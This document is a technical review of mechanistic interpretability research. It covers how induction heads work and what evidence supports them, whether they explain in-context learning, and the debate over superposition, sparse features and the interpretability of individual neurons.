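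At the first 13 there is no match, so all the scores are zero and the toy head would copy a little of every token. Elhage and colleagues found that real induction heads attend to the start token in this case. The start token's value vector is small, so the heads write almost nothing. The attention pattern alone can therefore make a head seem active when it has almost no effect.

A single layer cannot do this, because all its heads read the stream as it was before that layer. At that point the vector at 42 contains nothing about the 7 before it. The right continuation of "7, 42, 13, 7" is 42, and that of "42, 7, 13, 7" is 13, but a head at the last 7 can score each earlier position only by the token there and its place in the sequence. A head that always attended two places back would solve the first sequence and fail on the second.

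Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested whether this is what one-layer models lack. They changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key at each position with the key at the previous one, in a proportion learned during training. With that change, even one-layer models developed the marked improvement in prediction later in a text that otherwise appeared only in deeper models.

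### Evidence in the weights

Elhage and colleagues looked for the circuit in the weights of a trained two-layer model by measuring how much each second-layer head reads from each first-layer head. For keys, their composition score is

‖W_QK · W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖)

W_QK belongs to the later head and W_OV to the earlier one. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. In the nine-number example, the score is 0.58. If the induction head built its keys from the current-token group, where the earlier head writes nothing, the score would be 0. Random matrices also give scores above 0, so the researchers subtracted the score expected by chance.

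A high score shows that one head uses another's output, but doesn't show what it uses it for. If the heads form an induction circuit, two more things should be true. The combined matrix W_QK · W_OV should match each token with itself, so that a 7 attends to positions preceded by 7, and the OV circuit should make each token raise its own logit. Elhage and colleagues tested both predictions with eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor, which is negative if the direction flips. For the OV circuit, expanded from tokens to logits, a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. A random matrix should have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

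All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues on both measures. The researchers had noticed these heads because of their high composition scores, but a high score doesn't require positive eigenvalues, so the result is separate evidence.

The eigenvalue test does not prove copying. For example, in a model with two tokens, the first token might change the two logits by −1 and 2, and the second might change them by −3 and 4. Both eigenvalues, 1 and 2, are positive, yet the first token lowers its own logit. Elhage and colleagues describe positive eigenvalues as copying "on average", and what they found when they inspected the full tables agreed with the test.

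A later correction made the two-layer model look less simple. The original chart showed substantial composition only between the induction heads and one previous-token head, but a bug in the researchers' software had filtered out other kinds of composition. In the corrected chart, the previous-token head remains as important, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

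### The test on repeated random tokens

Calculations with weights become much harder in large models with MLP layers, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head must show both prefix matching and copying. In prefix matching, the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In copying, its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

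Random tokens matter because a model may have memorised ordinary phrases, and could predict "Potter" after "Harry" without looking at the earlier text. If 7 and 42 are random choices from a vocabulary of 50,000, the training data give no reason to expect 42 after 7, so the model can get 42 only from the first copy of the sequence. Olsson and colleagues point out that random tokens also rule out the simpler method of copying found in one-layer models. The copying heads in those models attend to earlier tokens that would be plausible next, and in a random sequence no token is more plausible than another.

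On the first copy, no model can average a loss below about 10.8, the natural logarithm of 50,000. A clear fall in loss on the second copy shows that the model uses the first one. Attention patterns then show which heads might be responsible.

Ablation tests whether a head affects the output by removing it. In the nine-number circuit, removing the previous-token head leaves every attention score at 0, so the second 7 attends equally to all five positions. The logit of 7 becomes 2, those of 42 and 13 become 1, and the probability of 42 falls from 98% to 21%. Direct logit attribution would have attributed nothing to the previous-token head, because it affects the logits only indirectly. Olsson and colleagues performed more than 50,000 head ablations across their models, but none in the largest ones. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all the benefit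 of having more text to read.

### What an ARENA learner codes

The ARENA notebook "Intro to Mech Interp" takes learners through most of this evidence. According to arena-in-12-weeks' *Introduction to mechanistic interpretability*, an independent companion to the notebook, learners start by loading GPT-2 Small in TransformerLens and inspecting its tokens, weights and attention patterns. They then switch to a model with two layers of 12 heads each and no MLP layers or layer normalisation. They feed it a random block of tokens followed by a copy of the same block, and compare the loss on the two.

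Learners next write functions that search all 24 heads for four patterns: attention to the previous token, to the current token, to the first token, and to the position an induction head should read. In a grid with the reading positions as rows and the positions they read from as columns, the induction pattern is a diagonal stripe. For a repeated block of N tokens, the stripe lies N − 1 places to the left of the main diagonal. Learners average the weights along it to get an induction score. For the circuit above, the weights at the second 7, 42 and 13 are 0.93, 0.92 and 0.90, so the score is 0.92. It is easy to get the indices wrong because the start token shifts every position by one but leaves the distances between positions unchanged.

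In this model, heads 1.4 and 1.10 usually score high, and 0.7 is a prominent previous-token head. The first number is the layer, and counting starts at 0. arena-in-12-weeks recommends repeating the search with other random blocks, and then with a second half that doesn't repeat the first. The stripe should weaken when the second half doesn't repeat.

A stripe shows only where a head reads. *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp*, another study guide, treats it as a clue that narrows the search before attribution, ablation and weight analysis, which later parts of the notebook cover. Learners write hooks, short functions that read or overwrite an activation during a run, and use them to ablate heads. They also multiply out the QK and OV circuits and calculate composition scores. A special matrix class stores the OV table as two factors with 6.4 million entries in total, so learners don't have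 to fill in the whole table. For lower-level practice, the Transformer Circuits Thread has exercises in writing the individual weights of attention heads by hand.

### Heads that fit the definition in unexpected ways

A head can pass the test on random tokens by using a different circuit. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of one in GPT-2, which encodes each token's position in the residual stream. At the second 7 (position 4 in the table), an earlier head attends to the first 7 and copies its position, 1, into the stream. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one in its query, so it attends to position 2. This is Q-composition, so a search for K-composition with a previous-token head would miss it.

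Activation patching could distinguish the two circuits. A researcher could replace the first 42's vector after the first layer with one from a run in which a different token came before 42. The induction head should then stop attending to the first 42 if the match depends on the keys, but not if the head follows a position stored at the second 7. The two-layer model in ARENA can't use the GPT-2 mechanism because its heads receive positions only in their queries and keys, so they can't copy positions.

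Other heads pass the test and also do something else. Head 1.4 in the ARENA model behaves like an induction head on repeated tokens, but on ordinary prose it can attend mainly to the first token. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. When a text gave the same sentence in English, French and German, the head attended to the word in an earlier version that corresponded to the next word in the current one. They suspect that later layers process the head's output further, which would explain why it often did not directly raise the logit of the correct next token.

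Another head in that model scored 0.94 and 0.69. The researchers gave it lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions in earlier lines of the same type, even when a line of another type shared one of the words.

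So the test identifies what a head can do on one unusual kind of input, which may be a small part of what it does elsewhere. The measurements also form a continuum, so researchers have to choose a cutoff. Saanum (2025) defines an induction head by its attention alone, so the translation head would qualify despite its low copying score.

### The 2025 revision

*Revisiting A Mathematical Framework with the Language of Features* (Olah, 2025) redescribes these circuits in terms of features, which researchers could not extract from superposition in 2021. For any feature X, prev(X) means "X was present at the previous token", and say(X) is a feature that makes the model produce X. A previous-token head turns X into prev(X), and a copying head turns X into say(X). An induction head has the same OV circuit as a copying head, but its QK circuit matches X at the current position with prev(X) at an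 earlier one. The three groups of numbers in the worked example correspond to X, prev(X) and say(X) for three tokens.

This also explains why the eigenvalue tests worked. In a small model, a token's embedding is close to a feature for that token, and its row of the unembedding is close to the matching "say" feature. If the head copies, a table from embeddings to unembedding rows is roughly diagonal, with positive entries on the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are positive.

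In the revised account, X need not be a token. The same circuit would match months if X were "a month", or translate if X were the meaning of a word in any language. Elhage and colleagues had already noticed heads in slightly larger models that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. The revision offers a natural description of such heads but no new experiments, and Anthropic asked readers to treat the collection containing it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

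### When no single head does the job

The corrected composition chart suggested that matching can involve more than one earlier head. *Induction head circuits for longer sequences* describes one such case in a two-layer attention-only model, where an induction head combines with a head that stores a kind of average of the last four or five tokens. Together, they can predict the next token in repeated sequences of two to five tokens. The average roughly records which tokens came before, so it can help find the right place when the current token appears several times earlier in the text.

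*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests the standard account more strictly, again in a two-layer attention-only model. Causal scrubbing replaces internal values with values from other inputs that a hypothesis treats as equivalent, then checks whether the model still performs as well. The method helped validate which components and computations mattered, but the researchers did not arrive at hypotheses that were fully specific or fully understandable to a person, even though this is one of the simplest models that can contain an induction head.

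One possible reason is attention superposition, the idea that a model spreads one attention-based computation over several heads while each head takes part in several computations. Two heads could, for example, correct the "keep in bay" error together. Suppose they attend to "keep" with different weights and change the logits as follows:

| | Attention to "keep" from "in" | Attention to "keep" from "at" | Effect on "mind" at full attention | Effect on "bay" at full attention |
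|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | −1 |
| Head 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −1 | 3 |

After "keep … in", "mind" gains 0.6 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.6, and "bay" gains −0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 0. After "keep … at", the two values swap. The heads get both phrases right only in combination. If a researcher ablates head 2, head 1 favours "mind" even after "at". A researcher who studied one head at a time would end up with two puzzling descriptions and miss the simple rule.

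If real models do this often, the head is not always the right unit for explaining attention. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain why a head attends from one position to another using pairs of features, one at each position, instead of giving the whole head a single label.

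## Whether induction heads explain learning from context

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might do much more than repeat earlier text. They hypothesized that large models contain heads that work like the induction heads of two-layer models but also accept inexact matches. If a text contains A* followed by B*, and later something similar to A*, such a head predicts something similar to B*. They suggested that these heads, exact and inexact, carry out most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning means using the text in the prompt to predict better, without changing the weights. Olsson and colleagues called their evidence "preliminary and indirect".

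### Two meanings of in-context learning

Researchers most often use the term "in-context learning" for few-shot learning. The prompt contains a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", and the researcher checks whether the model continues with "Cairo".

Olsson and colleagues instead measured how much easier prediction becomes as a text goes on, by comparing the average loss at the 50th token with the average loss at the 500th. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. If that probability is 10% at the 50th token and 15% at the 500th, the losses are 2.3 and 1.9, and the difference is 0.4. Later researchers call this quantity the token-loss difference.

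This measure covers ordinary text and doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, but it doesn't isolate any particular ability. A model can score well just by repeating the names in a novel. Fully trained models with more than one layer all scored about 0.4, whether they had two layers or 13 billion parameters. The large models predicted better at every position, but they gained most of that advantage within the first ten tokens, so it largely cancelled out in the subtraction. Few-shot accuracy, by contrast, generally rises with model size.

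### The six arguments

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. The small ones had one to six layers, with or without MLP layers, and the large ones had between 13 million and 13 billion parameters. The researchers made six arguments and graded each one for two claims, that induction heads do some of the in-context learning and that they do most of it. The table gives the grades in that order, with a dash where the researchers gave none.

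| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form just as the score jumps (correlational) | medium / medium | medium / medium | medium / medium |
| Changing the architecture moves both events (interventional) | medium / medium | medium / medium | weak / weak |
| Ablating induction heads lowers the score (causal) | strong / strong | strong / medium | – / – |
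| Some induction heads also do abstract tasks | – / – | – / – | plausibility / plausibility |
| The known circuit should help with later tokens (mechanistic) | strong / weak | strong / – | medium / – |
| Small and large models look alike on these measures | – / – | – / – | analogy / analogy |

Changing the architecture to use mixed keys allows induction in a single layer. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump in learning from context, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that induction is the minimum a model needs for the jump, but larger models might add other mechanisms.

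The ablations gave the strongest evidence, since small attention-only models lost almost all of their in-context learning score without induction heads. Removing most other heads raised the score, probably because context can help more when a model is worse at ordinary prediction. In models with MLP layers, some in-context learning could come from interactions between attention and MLP layers, which makes an ablation harder to interpret.

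The researchers did not ablate heads in the large models, so their case that induction heads account for most learning from context there rested on correlations, a few examples such as the translation head, and the resemblance to small models. The main alternative, which they raised themselves, is that large models have many more heads, and other combinations of them could form at the same time as the induction circuit and together contribute more.

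### The abrupt change in training

Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, induction heads formed and the token-loss difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. The change was large enough to cause a visible bump in the overall loss curve. Two changes on the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book are also what induction should produce. The models became better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

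More than 75% of the final score developed in this period, but induction heads may not be responsible for all of it. The models may have learned then to combine heads from different layers, which would make induction and other mechanisms possible at the same time. The timing is also less precise for the large models, which had only 14 or 15 saved snapshots.

The period is not the same for every model. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with different batch sizes (B, the number of sequences per update) and context sizes (C, the number of tokens per sequence). They found that induction heads start to form after about

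574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

training tokens. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 46 million tokens for a batch of 16 and about 407 million for a batch of 512. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. How strong the heads became depended on how often pairs of tokens recurred in the text.

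Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied why the change is so sudden. They trained two-layer attention-only models to label images from examples in the prompt, and held chosen activations fixed throughout training. They identified three parts of the circuit that each develop smoothly, including the part that copies the label. Gradual progress on these parts can look like a sudden change in the whole circuit. If a prediction needs all three parts and each works half the time, it succeeds in only 12.5% of cases (0.5³), but if each works 90% of the time, it succeeds in 73%.

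Their models also had redundant induction heads. Removing the strongest one left accuracy at about 98%, and so did removing all the other heads in its layer instead. An experimenter who removed one head at a time would conclude that hardly any of them mattered.

Transplanting the circuit gives more direct evidence of what it causes. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) describes models given a preliminary round of training on natural language. After 10 million words of main training, their perplexity (e to the power of the loss) was 45% lower than that of models that started from random weights. Grafting a single induction circuit into a random model gave about 80% of this benefit at 30 million words. By 300 million words, however, the advantage from the full preliminary training had shrunk to 1%. The circuit causes a large early improvement, but ordinary training soon provides the same benefit.

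### Few-shot learning and function-vector heads

Ablations in larger models at first seemed to extend the 2022 result to few-shot learning. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In one task, the model had to label sequences such as "X H X H" as "Foo" if two letters alternated and "Bar" if they didn't. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B was right 91.3% of the time; guessing would give 50%. Ablating the 1% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, about ten heads, reduced its accuracy to 59.7%. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers reduced it only to 85.9%.

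Crosbie and Shutova also kept the heads but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens. Accuracy fell to 65.3%, so most of the drop from ablating the heads came from losing this attention pattern. Ablation had a smaller effect in InternLM2-20B, where removing 1% of heads reduced accuracy on the same task from 88.1% to 73.4%.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, reached a different conclusion after separating induction heads from function-vector heads. A function vector is an internal vector that represents a task, such as "give the antonym". To find the heads that produce it, researchers average each head's output over many prompts for the task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and replace the head's output with its average. A head scores highly if the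 replacement raises the probability of the correct answer.

Yin and Steinhardt examined 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads did not overlap, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. But function-vector heads tended to score higher on induction than about 90 to 95% of all heads, which makes a simple ablation misleading. Suppose the two best induction heads are A, which only does induction, and B, which also carries task information. If both are ablated, any loss of accuracy could be due to B's other role.

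They therefore repeated the ablations but left the top heads of the other type intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still hurt it substantially. But induction heads mattered more for the token-loss difference in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed with size. In the smallest model, the two types had similar effects on few-shot accuracy.

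Much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues therefore comes from the two meanings of in-context learning. The conflict with Crosbie and Shutova is harder to explain this way because they also measured few-shot accuracy. They did not spare function-vector heads, and the answers in their tasks were labels already in the prompt, so copying could help. However, sparing head B in the example shows only that the model can do without A, not which of B's two roles it needs.

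### Copying whole words and meanings

The 2022 hypothesis included inexact matches, so a fair test should also consider heads that copy something more abstract than a token. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues looked for such heads in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Suppose a tokeniser splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". When the word is about to recur, a head that copies tokens should raise the probability of "w", while a head that copies the whole word should already carry information about "ax". To find heads that copy whole words, they patched each head's output into a run on an unrelated prompt and measured the probability of "ax" one step later.

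The heads with large effects are called concept induction heads. They mostly attend to the end of a word, where earlier research had found information about the whole word, while token induction heads attend to the next token to copy. The rankings for the two types of head had little overlap.

Ablating the concept heads made Llama-2-7B worse at translating and producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at literal copying. Ablating the token heads stopped it from copying nonsense, but it could still copy English words and translate. With 32 token heads ablated, it paraphrased a sentence it should have repeated. With the same ablation, Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The results for token heads in Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

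Concept heads and function-vector heads also appear to do different jobs. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept heads from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and patched them into a prompt translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to answer with the Chinese word for "child". When they patched function-vector heads instead, the output language changed but the word stayed the same. The two jobs are not fully separate, since in both Llama models the same head ranked first for concept copying and for function vectors.

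These results support the idea that models perform a kind of induction on meanings. But Olsson and colleagues had pointed to heads that both copied random tokens and did abstract tasks, whereas here other heads mainly did the abstract copying. Whether the results support their hypothesis depends on how similar a mechanism has to be to count as induction. The case would be clearer if researchers could derive the concept heads' attention from the weights, as they did for the two-layer circuit.

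### Training a model with less reason to copy

Ablating induction heads in a trained model can't show whether the model needed them earlier in training to develop other abilities. Yin and Steinhardt saw many function-vector heads begin as induction heads, and never the reverse, and suggested that induction might help function-vector heads develop. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the role of induction by changing how models were trained.

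They trained a model with a billion parameters but ignored its errors on any token that completed a pair already seen in the text. If "Harry Potter" had occurred before, for example, the model's prediction after the next "Harry" did not count in training when the next token was "Potter". This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. After 5,000 steps, the model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model. A third model, for which they ignored the same number of tokens at random, reached 93.5%, so having fewer tokens to learn from did not cause the drop.

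In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80% at some point, typically in a sudden spike early in training that later faded. In the altered model only one head ever did, and it developed gradually. Yet the altered model averaged 19.5% at the end of training on 34 few-shot tasks that require more than copying, such as naming capitals, while the normal model averaged 20.6%. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the correct one may appear among the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues prevented this, the altered model scored 22.1% and the normal one 15.1%. Function-vector heads still developed in the altered model, and they still mattered.

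The token-loss difference suggested the opposite, because it jumped in the normal model and got worse in the altered one. When the researchers used only texts in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token could be copied, the jump in the normal model disappeared, so the well-known jump mostly measures copying.

This is strong evidence that few-shot learning does not need the sudden appearance of strong induction heads. It may still need some prefix matching, since a weaker form remained. The main comparison also used only one training run per condition, and accuracy on many tasks was low, though a comparison of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

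### Where the question stands

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) found the same split between the two measures in three models: a standard model with 3 billion parameters, a model grown by repeatedly duplicating layers during training, and a model that runs one block of layers twice. In all three, ablating function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than ablating induction heads did, and the reverse held for the token-loss difference. But the grown and looped models relied more on induction heads for both measures than the standard model did, so the importance of these heads also depends on a model's architecture and training.

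Kapl and colleagues also measured the loss at each position separately. With 9% of the standard model's heads ablated, removing function-vector heads raised the loss more than removing induction heads, even late in the text. The token-loss difference does not reflect this because the loss also rises early in the text. An ablation that raises the loss by 0.3 at both the 50th and the 500th token leaves the difference unchanged. Even on ordinary text, a large effect on this score does not show that induction heads are the most important heads for prediction.

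Even when ablating an induction head has a large effect on copying, other components may contribute as much or more. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports the effect of ablating the top induction head in eight small open models. In Pythia-70M, this lowered a copying score by 1.41, but removing the MLP layer at the same depth lowered it by 2.16. The comparison is uneven because an MLP layer is a much larger component than one head, but copying in these models clearly depends on more than the attention circuit.

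The claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning is still well supported. The stronger claim that they account for most of it has good support for the token-loss difference in small attention-only models. For few-shot learning in standard models with one to seven billion parameters, the evidence now counts against the stronger claim, at least if "induction head" means a head that copies tokens. Crosbie and Shutova tested the largest model in these ablation studies, which had 20 billion parameters, but they did not separate its induction heads from its function-vector heads.

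## Why single neurons may not be the units of meaning

Some attention heads are hard to label because they do several jobs, and the same problem arises in MLP layers. A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. The most famous example, in the early image-recognition network InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models at first looked even harder to interpret. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by its most generous measure.

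### Polysemanticity, directions and superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about what makes a neuron fire. The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about how models encode features. It holds that each feature has its own direction, and that an activation vector is roughly the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

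Suppose "is about Paris" has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "is in French" has the direction (0.8, −0.6). A text with the first feature at strength 2 and the second at strength 1 gives the vector (2, 1). Its dot product with the first direction is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and with the second it is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, so a later layer can recover both strengths exactly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* relied on directions of this kind in the experiment that swapped "spider" for "ant".

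Superposition is the further claim that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles to each other, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others.

Some of these ideas can be true without the others. If the two numbers in the Paris example were neurons, both would respond to both features, but there would be no superposition, because two features fit into two dimensions without overlapping. The linear hypothesis would also hold in a network where every feature had its own neuron. But if a layer stores more features than it has neurons, at least one neuron must respond to more than one feature.

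In a space with many dimensions, the overlap between directions can be small. Two random unit vectors in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream typically have a dot product of about 0.04 in magnitude, where 1 would mean the same direction. If 20 other features are active at strength 1, together they typically shift the reading of any one feature by about 0.16.

### Why sparse features are worth packing

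*Toy Models of Superposition*, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues published in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2022, showed that training can produce superposition. In the simplest version, a network receives five features as numbers between 0 and 1, squeezes them into two numbers, and tries to rebuild all five:

h = W · x

output = ReLU(Wᵀ · h + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature, and b holds a learned constant for each output. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance the researchers chose for each feature. They also chose how often each feature was zero.

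When the features were almost always active, the network gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and left out the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was zero 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. ARENA learners train this model themselves.

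An idealised pentagon has five directions of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product with that feature's direction, subtracts 0.309 and sets negative results to zero.

| Feature | Angle | Dot product, only 1 active | Reading | Dot product, 1 and 3 active | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 0.691 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.309 | 0 | 0.618 | 0.309 |
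| 3 | 144° | −0.809 | 0 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.809 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.309 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

With one active feature, the subtraction removes all the interference, at the price of a reading of 0.691 instead of 1. With features 1 and 3 active, both disappear and the network wrongly reports feature 2. (Neighbours cause no such trouble: if 1 and 2 are active, both read 1 and the rest read 0.)

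Packing helps if such collisions are rare. Suppose each feature is independently present 5% of the time, always at strength 1. Two or more then coincide on only 2.3% of inputs, and the pentagon's average total squared error is 0.04, compared with 0.14 for a network that stores two features perfectly and always outputs the average for the other three. If each feature is present half the time, two or more coincide on 81% of inputs, and the pentagon's error is 1.47, compared with 0.75 for the other network. Packing also needs the non-linear step, because nothing else removes the interference.

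The researchers built this network's inputs from separate, sparse features, so the experiment shows what training does with such features. It can't show that language has them or that large models store them this way.

### From superposition to learned dictionaries

The usual case for sparse autoencoders depends on four premises:

1. Most individual neurons cannot be interpreted.
2. The reason is superposition.
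3. Features are directions, and only a few are active at a time.
4. A method that looks for a few active directions can recover those features.

If the second premise is true, better tools for labelling neurons will not help, because the features are not in the individual neurons. Researchers then have to train a second network to find them.

The pentagon shows that the fourth premise doesn't follow from the third. When features 1 and 3 are both active, their directions add up to 0.618 times direction 2, so a method that picks the explanation with the fewest active features would wrongly choose feature 2 alone. Such methods need features that are rarely active together, or enough dimensions that the sum of two active features isn't mistaken for a third.

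### Was superposition the right diagnosis?

Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, helped gather the early evidence for superposition but now believes he misread it. He thinks a network's own neurons and circuits are its understandable building blocks, and that researchers can study them without untangling them first.

In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They assumed the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no second published circuit with the same structure. He also now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises an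 MIT Technology Review report.

His retraining experiments are better evidence than these reinterpretations. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. When he retrained the network with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of them were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one car neuron for many kinds of car, and in larger versions that neuron split into several specific ones. This is evidence against the idea that lack of room forces networks to pack unrelated things together, because then the smallest versions should have had the most confusing neurons.

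This seriously weakens the second premise for one image classifier. The implications are less clear for language models, which have to represent far more than the categories in a photo collection.

The residual stream would still have superposition even if every neuron had one clear meaning. An MLP layer has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, and each neuron writes along its own direction. If those directions represent different features, the stream must hold more features than it has dimensions. Cammarata's argument is about neurons, so there is still reason to look for features in the stream by other means.

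### How readable are neurons in language models?

Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, bears on the first premise. In most current models, a neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream. One is a gate, which shuts the neuron off when the gate is near zero. The other can be positive or negative, so the neuron can be strongly active in either direction. Cammarata counts each direction, or pole, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

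These figures depend on what counts as one job. One of Cammarata's neurons began by detecting "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Cammarata calls this spread to related patterns recursive generalization. A researcher who saw only the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic. The figures also depend on how many weak activations the auditor includes. A "Titanic" neuron activates most strongly for the ship, but it also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and warns against relying too heavily on the score.

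*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, replaced much of this judgement with measurements. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer is divided into many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its strongest activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

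Tigges and colleagues next traced which earlier neurons caused each strong activation and which later ones used it, and grouped activations that worked in similar ways into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one dominant mode. This is a better test than whether the texts look alike, because it is based on what the network does with the activation. Exceptions include a "Colorado" neuron with a rare mode for tornadoes, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

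Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways:

- Given only the description, a judge model predicted whether the neuron would fire on a passage with 95% accuracy when the alternatives were random text.
- Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description repaired 73% of the damage from ablating it, relative to the most that such a repair could achieve.
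- Agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy because a random passage will rarely mention Colorado or a related topic. A harder version would use passages about related topics, such as Utah. The simulation result is more convincing because the simulation must produce the right values on individual tokens, and the test checks how those values affect the model.

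### What a neuron writes

A neuron that fires in two unrelated contexts may still do the same thing in both. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron fires on prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel and about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper, and in both cases it adds "John" to the residual stream. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and an automated description of what activates it does not mention John.

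Because a neuron's output vector is fixed, researchers can interpret it once instead of inspecting thousands of texts. Shone and Dunlap did this with the J-lens and found that, in the cases they sampled, neurons wrote two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be readable.

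The 1% figure counts only what the J-lens can detect, so it could miss a second concept that has no single-token name.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful in practice. The neurons they selected detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with the neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

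### Sparse in proportion, but not in number

The most detailed reply to Goodfire concerns the 92.2%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token if their loss may rise by at most 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs still rose steeply. The same happened in every family of dense models, which have no separate experts:

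| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
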